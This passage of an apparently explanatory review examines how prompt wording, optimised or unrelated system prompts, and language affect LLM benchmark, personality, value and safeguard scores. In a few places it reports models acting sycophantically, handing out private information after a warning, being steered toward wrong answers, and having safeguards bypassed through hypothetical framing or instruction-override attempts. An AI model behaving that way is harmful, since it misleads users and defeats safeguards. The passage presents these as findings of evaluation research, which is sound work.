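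The order of an autoprompt's tokens also matters, though. Shuffling them usually kept the model from producing the same continuation, even with the last token left in place. The results also vary by model. The researchers could shorten only 27% of the autoprompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of their six models trained to follow instructions. The continuations averaged only about eight tokens, so these experiments don't show how an autoprompt would affect a long chain of reasoning.

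### Optimised system prompts

A search for a fluent system prompt can aim to improve performance on many tasks at once. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) used a search much like the multilingual one described earlier, combining sentences from a collection of 9,000. The collection started with 300 prompts written by people, and GPT-4o expanded it. *SPRIG* scored a sample of the combinations on 42 benchmarks.

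The winning prompts were tested on new questions from the same benchmarks, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They raised the average score by about 10% over an empty system prompt, significantly more than "Let's think step by step" did. Gains were largest in mathematics and reasoning and smallest on knowledge questions, because a prompt can't supply the missing knowledge.

The winning prompts usually contained two or three sentences about step-by-step reasoning and about as many telling the model how to behave, such as to restate the question first. Behaviour sentences lowered accuracy on average in the multilingual study, but a search can find the few that help.

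ProTeGi, a separate optimiser that writes a new instruction for each task, did slightly better, and using both methods together did better still. Zhang, Ergen and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods help in different ways, and point out that 28% of questions were answered correctly under only one of the two prompts. Some of that 28% is probably noise, since answers can also change between right and wrong with two equally good prompts.

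The prompts transferred well to other languages but not to other models. An English system prompt significantly improved scores on four of five multilingual benchmarks not used in the search. When the researchers moved a prompt to another model of similar size, most of the extra gain disappeared. On larger models from the same families, the system prompt alone did not significantly improve scores, and combining it with ProTeGi added 1.6%. The abstract nevertheless describes the prompts as generalising effectively across model families and sizes.

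### Searching for unrelated prompts

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system prompt unrelated to the task can raise a score. To start each search, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidate prompts, under instructions to avoid the benchmark's subject and any advice on solving it. A word filter then rejected candidates with forbidden terms, such as "calculate" and "equation" for mathematics. In each of three further rounds, Qwen wrote 24 variations on the best five prompts, bringing the total to 96 candidates per search.

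One winning prompt for arithmetic describes an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol survives. It tells the model to keep its words "minimal and heavy" and to put that symbol after "Final answer:".

The study tested four target models on seven benchmarks: GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), MuSR (reasoning about stories), and MedQA, GPQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge questions). It compared the unrelated prompts with seven standard human-designed prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that writes and improves prompts for a particular task. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. The second column gives the highest average that any standard method achieved for each model.

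| Target model | Best standard method | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt for each benchmark | One unrelated prompt for all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The table also compares human-written with machine-written prompts. The standard methods beat PromptWizard on the two small models and lost to it on the two larger ones. But PromptWizard could learn from scored examples, while the standard methods stayed fixed. A fairer test would let people revise their prompts over the same number of trials.

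The unrelated prompts clearly beat every alternative only on the 27B model. The difference is especially clear on GPQA, where Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish.

| Target model | Best standard method on GPQA | Unrelated prompt | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.67% | 32.22% | 29.26% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.00% | 31.85% | 29.26% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.44% | 33.33% | 35.56% |
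| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.11% | 54.44% | 55.19% |

The paper's summary of the gibberish test gives lower baselines for Llama and OLMo, 28.89% and 25.56%, and calls them the best standard scores. However, they come from one method, and other methods scored higher in the paper's main results. Compared with those higher scores, neither odd kind of prompt helps Llama, and the gibberish helps OLMo by about one point.

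The scores are all consistent with a test set of 90 questions, so 41.11% is 37 correct answers and 54.44% is an average of 49. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. Chance is much less likely to explain the 27B model's results as a whole. On GSM8K, which has over 1,300 test problems, its score rose from 83.1% with the best standard method to 92.0%.

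### Whether the prompts were really unrelated

The word filter removed each task's vocabulary but not its structure. The winning GPQA prompt for the 27B model describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, and asks for that tile's letter. A reader could recognise this as a multiple-choice question. The single prompt that worked across all benchmarks for this model is a direct instruction rather than a story. It tells the model to give only the result, without introductions, explanations or conclusions.

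Batorski and colleagues compared the vectors that a language model produces for each text and found that the prompts were about as similar to the task descriptions as random text was. These vectors may reflect topic more than structure, so a story about tiles could seem unrelated to a science exam even if it indicates how to answer the questions.

The gibberish prompts also kept some plain English. Between strings of symbols, the printed example includes instructions to pick a mark, write no extra text and stop, and it ends with an instruction to give only the option letter after "Final answer:". The researchers conclude that these constraints can change behaviour without a coherent story. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that the gibberish itself had any effect. Testing the same English phrases without the gibberish could show whether it did.

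The researchers also searched for prompts that steer a model towards particular answers, and some worked. One kind made the 27B model choose the first option almost every time on three benchmarks, slightly more often than a direct order did. But the printed example includes the claim that only the first option has any presence, so it is close to an instruction to choose it.

Other steering results are weaker than they look. Prompts meant to produce wrong answers on MMLU-Pro succeeded 78–86% of the time, but random guessing among ten options would be wrong 90% of the time. Prompts meant to produce prime numbers on GSM8K did so in 14–15% of replies for all four models. The paper gives no rate without steering, so this may be how often the answers are prime anyway. Directly ordering the 27B model to produce primes raised its rate to 66%.

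### A limit on the length of replies

The 27B model's baseline scores suggest a problem with the set-up. It solved only 47–83% of the GSM8K problems under the standard methods, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, solved 87.6% of a sample in the study by Thakur and colleagues. The likely reason is a limit of 256 tokens per reply, reported in the appendix to *Spurious Prompts*, which could cut off a reply before its answer, as in the experiments with clipped English.

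The 27B model's lowest GSM8K scores came from methods that encourage long replies. It scored 47.3% when told to recall similar problems first and 54.1% when told to start with a more general question. Many of the winning prompts ask for few words. On OpenBookQA, whose easy questions need little working, the model scored between 92% and 96% under every method. The odd prompts may have helped mainly by making replies short enough to finish, which would explain this pattern.

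The winning MATH500 prompts don't fit this explanation as well. The one for the 27B model calls for a description of a scribe at work by candlelight, which should make replies longer. It still scored 46%, compared with 34% for the best standard method. The test set seems to have only 100 problems, so some of that gap could be chance. The model may also not have written the description.

Extraction failures could also contribute. In the steering experiments, the researchers added the "Final answer:" requirement to the direct orders to rule out differences in answer extraction. This makes the format the same, but doesn't help if a reply is cut off before its last line. Repeating the main experiment with a limit of several thousand tokens, and reporting how many replies reach it, would show how much of the gain remains.

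### The luck of the best prompt

Choosing the best of many prompts makes its score look too high. Suppose 96 prompts are equally good, and the target model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly under each of them. With 90 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 90), or about 5.2 percentage points. The highest of 96 independent scores will on average lie about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so

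expected best score ≈ 40% + 2.5 × 5.2 points ≈ 53%.

The top-scoring prompt looks 13 points better than it is, even though the search found no real improvement. Trying fewer prompts helps only a little, since the best of ten would still look about 8 points too good. Using four times as many questions would halve the error.

The real effect is usually smaller because a model tends to solve the easy questions and miss the hard ones under every prompt. If the results of any two prompts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 13 points to about 9. A search may also find a prompt that is truly better, in which case the winning prompt's score reflects both a real gain and luck.

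The 13-point gain on GPQA is the same size, but this kind of luck doesn't explain it, because Batorski and colleagues chose each prompt using one set of questions and tested it on another. If anything, the comparison favours the standard methods, because the table above uses the best of seven scores on the test questions.

### What a fresh test set does not fix

A fresh test set removes the inflation because the winning prompt's luck on the earlier questions does not carry over to new ones. The new score is still subject to chance, with a standard error of about 5 points on 90 questions. The inflation returns if researchers run several searches and report the one with the best test score.

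Testing prompts on new questions from the same benchmark can't reveal a fault that affects the whole experiment. For example, if a 256-token limit cuts off long replies, a search will favour prompts that keep replies short, and those prompts will do well on the test set for the same reason. Their gain could vanish without the limit.

Testing on questions outside the prompt search also doesn't make a comparison fair if only one model has a tuned prompt. On such questions from GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B scores 89.7% with a prompt that a search found for it, while Qwen3.5-27B scores 83.1% with the usual request for step-by-step reasoning. The larger model leads by 83.1% to 77.0% when both get the step-by-step request, and by 92.0% to 89.7% when each gets its own searched prompt.

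Giving every model the same tuned prompt isn't neutral either, because such prompts often suit the model and benchmark used to find them. Batorski and colleagues took prompts they had found for OLMo and tried them elsewhere. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Prompt | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found for OLMo on GSM8K | 89.7% | 37.8% | 36.5% |
| Found for OLMo on MATH500 | 84.8% | 25.3% | 18.1% |
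| Found for OLMo on MedQA | 14.2% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Found for the model itself on GSM8K | 89.7% | 53.2% | 38.7% |

With OLMo's arithmetic prompt, Qwen scored 15 points lower than with its own prompt, but Llama scored only 2 points lower than with its own. The near-zero scores in the third row probably reflect the answer format. MedQA is multiple-choice, and a prompt that asks for an option letter would ruin the score on problems whose answers are numbers. A prompt can work across benchmarks when the search includes all of them, as the single prompt for the 27B model did.

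Giving each model the same number of trials would make a comparison fairer, but scores also depend on which model writes the candidate prompts. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-27B wrote the candidates for every target model, including itself. When the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B wrote them instead, the 27B model's score on GSM8K fell from 92.0% to 79.3%, below that of the best standard method. OLMo's score fell from 89.7% to 75.0%, so the loss wasn't limited to the model that had written its own prompts.

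## Alignment and value measurements across wordings and languages

Evaluators also test how models behave, for example whether they lie, flatter people, refuse harmful requests or favour particular values. Many of these tests have no answer key, and a change of wording may be a good reason to reply differently. By contrast, an arithmetic problem has the same answer however someone words it, so a change in the score means something went wrong.

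Suppose two people ask for advice about the same business plan. One writes "Be blunt, is my business plan any good?" and the other writes "I'm nervous about sharing this, but what do you think of my plan?" A good adviser might answer the first bluntly and the second gently, but should give both the same verdict. If the adviser tells the first that the plan will lose money and the second that it looks promising, one of them has received bad advice. A score for warmth or candour could change whether the tone or the verdict changed, so evaluators have to decide beforehand which parts of a reply should stay the same.

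### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

In 2026, a small team on a training course for AI safety researchers spent five days testing how much rewording changes alignment scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each user message, with changes such as typos, new formatting, and different sentiment or framing. Fourteen models answered them in three tests. MASK measures honesty, APE measures whether a model tries to persuade the user, and the team's own test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Other language models graded the replies.

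The results did not support either of the team's expectations, that rewording would affect more capable models less and that changes of tone would matter more than surface changes. Most variations raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others, and the effect on a model in one test didn't predict the effect in the next. Many scores also started close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction.

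The experiment was too small to rule out consistent effects. It used only two original messages for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. Each model answered each original 20 times and each variation four times, so a model's honesty score under one variation is based on eight yes-or-no grades. If the model is honest half the time, that score has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The standard error of its difference from the original score is about 19 points, so a single model's score would have to change by nearly 40 points to stand out. Averaging over 14 models reduces this noise, but the average still covers only two honesty messages.

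One consistent effect was that models became more sycophantic when the message presented the situation as hypothetical. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for most of that trend. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 average effects would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and the team acknowledges the danger of singling out one result. The finding has some support from earlier research, which found that hypothetical framing can get around models' safeguards.

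This framing may not preserve the meaning. If a user asks a model to suppose that a claim is true, a model that goes along with the claim is following the request, but a judge could still grade the reply as sycophantic. A better test would end every conversation by asking the model directly whether the claim is true.

In the sycophancy test, rewording the user message changed almost all the models' scores more than repeating the original message did. Most models showed the same pattern in the other two tests, though less clearly. Wording therefore probably matters in some cases, though nobody can yet predict whether a given change will raise or lower a score. The team varied only the user message and suggested varying the system prompt next. Many alignment tests put the instructions that shape a model's behaviour in the system prompt, so its wording could matter more.

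### Personality questionnaires in several languages

Other researchers give models questionnaires designed for people. Digital Trends describes a 2026 paper in *Royal Society Open Science* in which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-statement questionnaire that scores five traits from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat answered it 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, and Le Chat also answered in French.

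The chatbots described themselves favourably in every language, as cooperative, dependable and rarely upset. Some scores shifted with the language. ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. Gemini scored higher for conscientiousness and lower for negative emotionality in Mandarin. No chatbot fully matched survey data from people in the corresponding country, whether the United States, China or France.

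The two shifts in open-mindedness are tiny. Each trait has 12 statements, so moving one answer by one step changes the trait's score by 0.08, which is more than ChatGPT-4o's shift of 0.07 between English and Mandarin. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that, on an older version of the inventory, people averaged 3.98 on openness, with a standard deviation of 0.66, and GPT-4o averaged 4.68. ChatGPT-4o's shift is about a tenth of that standard deviation, and a tenth of the gap between GPT-4o and the average person.

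GPT-4o's openness score also varied between repeated runs in the same language, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If it varied as much in the Chinese researchers' experiment, the difference between two averages of 30 runs would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a shift of 0.07 could easily be chance. The two experiments used different questionnaires and settings, so this is only a rough check.

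Even a large shift would be hard to interpret, because comparing averages requires scalar invariance, and a chatbot that answers 30 times is still a single respondent. The repeated runs estimate its answers in each language precisely, but they can't show whether the Mandarin statements measure the same trait as the English ones. Researchers would need many models that differ in the trait to test that. Digital Trends reports that the design couldn't separate the effect of language from training data, model design or the way the chatbots interpreted the translated statements.

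A model may not have the trait that a personality questionnaire is meant to measure. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Aren't Human* that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. If they are right, translating the questionnaire better won't solve the problem. The scores could still be a useful record of how a model describes itself, but it would take separate evidence to show that a model with a higher conscientiousness score does more careful work.

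Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, gave GPT-4o another personality questionnaire and found a "weak yet significant variation" between languages. They attribute part of this variation to the language itself rather than the translation. According to UOC, the researchers' university, in *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes*, the languages were English, Hebrew, Brazilian Portuguese, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish, and the translations came from Google Translate.

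Amidei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer in English as a native speaker from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or Ireland, and the answers followed national stereotypes. Because the instruction named the country, the result is weak evidence about what happens when a user simply writes in another language. It does suggest one way language could affect answers, since a model might treat a prompt in Turkish as a hint to answer like a stereotypical Turk.

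Researchers can rate what a model says in conversation instead of giving it a questionnaire. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality expressed in English and Japanese dialogues. Language had no uniform effect. When the prompt assigned a neurotic personality, emotional stability was generally low in both languages, but the neuroticism was weaker in Japanese when the prompt also asked for a salesperson with a rational style. It could be reasonable to portray a Japanese salesperson as hiding nervousness, so here too a different score isn't necessarily a mistake.

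### Ratings of social values

Value ratings have produced larger differences. In an informal test, a researcher asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6) to rate sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". The test used 20 samples for each topic and language. With Arabic prompts, ratings were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Ratings for democracy, free speech and gender equality were comparatively stable. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively high.

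The typical spread between languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.9 for Opus 4.6, and 4.2 for each of the smaller models. The difference between large and small models was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Sonnet 4.6 rated nearly everything between 60 and 70, but in Hindi it refused all 20 times. An average rating can't represent those refusals, which may be the biggest difference in the data.

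Two weaknesses in the question could account for some of the shifts. First, it combines importance and positivity, though a person might consider religion very important but not very positive. A translation could put more weight on one of the two. Second, it doesn't specify the society. A model prompted in Arabic may answer about an Arabic-speaking society, so its ratings could differ between languages without being inconsistent. Naming the country in every version would test this. If the Arabic and English ratings for "society in Canada" still differed, that would be much stronger evidence of inconsistency.

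Twenty samples also give a precise rating for one translation without showing how another translation would have scored. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* has a better design in this respect because it asked for ratings from 1 to 7 in English and Chinese using four differently worded templates, so readers can compare the effect of language with the effect of wording. It also collected free-text replies but left the measures calculated from them out of the results, partly because the English and Chinese lists of positive and negative words were different instruments, and a difference between the languages could have come from the lists. Another reason was a 256-token limit, which cut off 24% to 69% of the replies from the four models with complete records.

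Comparing the shifts with opinion surveys could show whether they follow the views of each language's speakers. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with data from the World Values Survey. But even a perfect match would not settle whether the model should behave this way. The match would be useful to someone who wants to know what most people in a country believe, but someone who asks for advice on a private decision might not want the majority's opinion. A bilingual person would also get different moral advice after switching languages.

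The contrast between English and Chinese also appears in less direct tests. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused and context-aware responses in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical ones in English. Neither style is wrong in itself, so it is again hard to say what a model's score should be.

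### Claude's conversations in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studies real conversations with Claude rather than responses to test prompts. It analyses 309,815 anonymised conversations in which the user wanted help with a subjective task, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and language, covering the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

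Anthropic's researchers started from 3,307 values they had found in an earlier study of Claude's replies and grouped them by hand into 339. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, and the researchers controlled for all three statistically. They then looked for values that tend to occur together and summarised them in four axes.

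| Axis | Meaning of the two ends | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user's wishes, or guarding against risk | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked | English | Arabic |
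| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished, confident answer | Dutch | Indonesian |

For the last two axes, the table gives Anthropic's examples of languages that lean each way. Languages differed most on warmth versus rigour and on candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to use polite language and humour and to praise people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different impressions of its quality.

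With over 15,000 conversations per language, the standard error of a language's average position is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so even trivial differences would be statistically significant. For scale, one model, Opus 4.7, was 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than average. If positions follow a bell curve, about 59% of its conversations are on the cautious side of the average, rather than 50%. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations. The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder.

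### Why the conversations can't isolate the effect of language

People who write to Claude in Hindi and people who write in Russian differ in more than language. Suppose Claude's replies are warm in 60% of conversations about personal problems and 20% of conversations about business, whatever the language. If half the Hindi conversations and a quarter of the Russian ones are about personal problems, and the rest are about business, 40% of the Hindi replies and 30% of the Russian ones will be warm. Claude would look warmer in Hindi, even though it treats both groups the same way.

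Anthropic's control for topic should remove a difference like this one, but how well it does so depends on how specific the categories are. Within "personal problems", for example, Hindi speakers might ask more about exams and Russian speakers more about divorce. Users may also differ in age, profession or writing style, and Anthropic lists such signals among the possible causes it has not yet studied.

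Controlling for the values a user expresses could also hide some of the effect of language, because those values are partly a result of Claude's behaviour. For example, a user who receives a warm first reply may write more warmly afterwards. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

The labels may also be biased. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them, and that Anthropic tested for language bias but couldn't fully rule it out. Hindi speakers have to choose between more and less respectful words for "you", so the labelling model might label a reply as respectful when it only follows ordinary grammar. In the earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), human reviewers found that 98.8% of the extracted values accurately represented the conversations. This supports the general method, but it doesn't show that the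 model applies each label equally often in every language.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that translates a few hundred real requests into all 20 languages, sends them to the same model, and grades both the original replies and their English translations. The users and topics would then be identical across languages. The requests would be less realistic, because a translated Russian request isn't what a Hindi speaker would have written. A shift that appeared in both the experiment and the real conversations would be good evidence that language itself changes Claude's behaviour.

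Digital Trends argues that the questionnaire study and Anthropic's study support each other because both found differences between languages. This support is weak because the questionnaire study measured how chatbots describe themselves, while Anthropic's measured how Claude talks to its users, and with enough data almost any two languages will differ in some way. It would be more convincing if both studies had found the same trait changing in the same direction.

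### Telling adaptation from inconsistency

Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude might be following each language's conversational norms, or its training might work less well in languages with less data. Both explanations could be true, and the average positions on the axes don't distinguish between them.

Warmth can affect the content of a model's replies as well as their tone. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made between 10% and 30% more mistakes on important topics such as medical advice, and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Models retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, so a change of tone alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Retraining is a much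 stronger intervention than a change of language, and nobody has shown that Claude makes more mistakes in Hindi because it is warmer there, but the result is a reason to check whether it does.

For the business plan, an evaluator could ask for a review in each language and then ask whether the person should invest their savings. If the answers about investing agree, the reviews differ mostly in manner. If Claude recommends the investment when asked in Hindi but advises against it when asked in Russian, given the same facts, few people would call that adaptation. When only the manner differs, speakers of the language are the best judges of whether it suits them. Anthropic suggests consulting them, and also asking users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions.

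### Safeguard tests by government institutes

Evaluators can describe a good reply in more detail when they test safeguards, which stop a model from helping with crimes or other harm. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea tested safeguards together in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Their network first presented the exercise in Paris in February 2025, so the two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are old by current standards.

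The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and people judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of replies were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. The report does not say which model had which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, within about 10–15%, including in some widely used languages as well as less-used ones. They were weakest against attempts to make a model ignore its instructions and strongest for intellectual property.

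Privacy was an exception. English replies were acceptable about 8% less often than those in the best other language for one model, and about 14% less often for the other. Some of this gap is probably luck, because picking the best score from several languages tends to overstate how good that language is. But annotators also noticed that the English replies often opened with a warning and then gave the private information anyway.

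That pattern also misled the LLM judge, which graded the same replies and often accepted one because it began with a warning. The table gives the share of replies on which the judge and the human annotators disagreed, for the six languages where that share was above 5%.

| Language | Disagreement between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
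| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

These rates are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. A language could have appeared safer under the judge's grades alone because the judge missed more failures in it. Vij and colleagues therefore used the human grades for their results. They recommend trying different judge models, and different wordings and languages for the judge's prompt.

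The human grades aren't perfectly comparable across languages either, because different people graded each language, often with little cross-checking. A stricter group of graders would make a language look less safe. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the replies, so differences between graders could explain up to a fifth. Most results also come from a single run, although repeated runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent.

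When testing attempts to override instructions, the institutes put the system instructions and the user's text into one message. This gives the model less information about which instructions have priority, so the results may not carry over to products with a separate system prompt.

Even in safety tests, the right answer can depend on location. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies according to the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and in that context some prompts written to test malicious use no longer tested it. In the Cantonese subset, replies were acceptable only in English about as often as they were acceptable only in Cantonese. The two languages therefore had similar rates of unacceptable replies, even though the model's replies often differed between them.

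Refusals also differed in style. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no, which the annotators attributed to politeness. A grader who looks for "I can't help with that" would miss these refusals and underestimate the refusal rate. An indirect refusal is an adaptation to the language if it withholds the harmful information, but giving that information after a polite warning is a failure in any language.

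## Which prompts a score should stand for

The government institutes could report a separate safeguard score for each of ten languages, but most benchmarks publish a single percentage. A benchmark with one English prompt gives no weight to any other wording. This may be enough to rank models, but a company whose customers write in Hindi or in hurried notes also needs to know whether the percentage applies to those customers.

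### When users' prompts differ from the test's

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which someone trained or tested a system and the inputs it meets in use. Let x be a prompt and y its correct answer. A benchmark draws pairs from one distribution, P_test(x, y), and users produce pairs from another, P_use(x, y). Each is a product of two parts,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often a prompt occurs and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer to it.

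If only P(x) differs between the benchmark and actual use, the mix of prompts has changed but the answer key is still right. For example, a benchmark might contain only carefully punctuated questions, while a third of users write informally. If a(x) is the model's chance of answering prompt x correctly, its expected score is Σ P(x) · a(x). An evaluator who knows the model's accuracy on each kind of prompt can therefore calculate its expected score for users by replacing the benchmark's weights with theirs. The benchmark's results for each kind of prompt it includes still hold, but its overall percentage doesn't describe the accuracy users will get.

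If P(y | x) differs between the test and use, the same prompt has a different right answer in each. The answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" depends on the country, and the answer to "How many people were hurt in yesterday's storm?" depends on the day. Reweighting can't fix this, because the answer key is wrong for some users. The evaluator needs a new key or a question that states the missing context. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put the date in their questions about current events. A faulty paraphrase causes the same problem within a test, because it changes the right answer but the evaluator keeps the old key.

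A prompt can also be unlike anything in the model's training data, not just new word for word, as almost every long prompt is. Outsiders usually can't check whether the training data contained anything similar. High scores on ordinary English are weak evidence of how well the model will handle such a prompt, and if the benchmark has no prompts like it, the evaluator has no score to reweight. The only remedy is to test such prompts directly, for example by adding Klingon instructions to the benchmark.

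### Perplexity as a measure of distance

Perplexity may be a poor measure of how far a prompt lies from the training data. The autoprompts that Kervadec and colleagues found, and the BabelTele shorthand that models wrote for each other, worked despite their high perplexity.

Prompts that look ordinary can also cause failures. Suzgun and colleagues altered questions to contain a subtly false premise. Models' scores fell from 88–96% on the original questions to 19–70% on the altered ones. The altered questions were probably about as predictable as the originals, although the researchers did not report perplexity.

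Perplexity could help an evaluator pick out unusual prompts to test, but it can't replace the test.

### How the mix of prompts can change the winner

Suppose an evaluator has tested two models on three kinds of prompt and knows how often customers use each kind. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 85% | 82% |
| Informal | 30% | 75% | 80% |
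| Unusual | 10% | 60% | 74% |

A benchmark with only standard prompts would put A ahead by 3 points. Weighted by use, the scores are

A: 0.6 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 79.5

B: 0.6 × 82 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 74 = 80.6,

so B leads by 1.1 points. As explained earlier, such a reversal requires a model-by-prompt interaction.

Unusual prompts put B ahead even though they make up only a tenth of use. Without them, and with standard and informal prompts still in a ratio of two to one, A would lead by 81.7 to 81.3. B takes the lead once unusual prompts make up more than about 2% of use. The company therefore needs a good estimate of how common unusual prompts are, but rare kinds of prompt are the hardest to count.

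The accuracy figures are uncertain too. If each of the six scores came from a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of B's lead would be about 1.6 points, which is larger than the lead. Giving both models the same questions would probably reduce that error. Reweighting also assumes that the informal prompts in the test resemble the ones customers write. If customers' informal questions are easier than the test's, or about other subjects, the 75% and 80% don't apply to them.

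### Mean, worst-case and best-case scores

An evaluator without usage data can still test several wordings, but must then decide how to summarise the results. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions under each of two prompts but misses a different 20 each time. Its mean score is 80%, and so is its score under the worse prompt. But it solves only 60 questions under both prompts, and all 100 under at least one. Each figure is useful for a different purpose.

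| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under one fixed prompt | Which model does better in exactly this set-up? |
| Mean over a pool of prompts | What accuracy should we expect from a prompt picked at random from the pool? |
| Mean weighted by use | What share of users' requests will the model get right? |
| Accuracy under a poor prompt | How well does the model do for someone who happens to write a bad prompt? |
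| Accuracy under the best prompt | How much could a developer gain by choosing the prompt well? |
| Share correct under every wording | On how many questions can we rely on the model, whichever tested wording we use? |
| Share correct under any wording | On how many questions does some tested wording lead to the right answer? |

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several of these scores for 13 models on four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept only those that differed enough from the original and passed two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. A model's mean score over all wordings was usually within 5 points of its score on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Models with higher original scores tended to have higher mean scores, so Faghih and colleagues consider the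 original wording a sound basis for comparing models overall.

Individual answers were less stable. The researchers counted how often a model's result on the original question differed from its most common result across the wordings. This mismatch rate reached 23%, in one case with no change in accuracy. But on two benchmarks, a result could be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, where it answered about 1% of questions correctly. Nearly all of those mismatches must be between a wrong answer and no answer, which matters less to someone who wants the right answer.

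A small share of faulty paraphrases can have a large effect on the share of questions answered correctly under every wording. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of about 1,250 paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the original. If 4% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has ten, about a third of the questions will have at least one faulty version. The mean is less affected, because one faulty paraphrase in ten changes a question's contribution only slightly. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% on the original wording to 89.7% on average, but still scored 93.6% when the researchers used its most common result for each question. It therefore failed mostly on a minority of wordings, which could be because the model is sensitive to wording or because those wordings are faulty.

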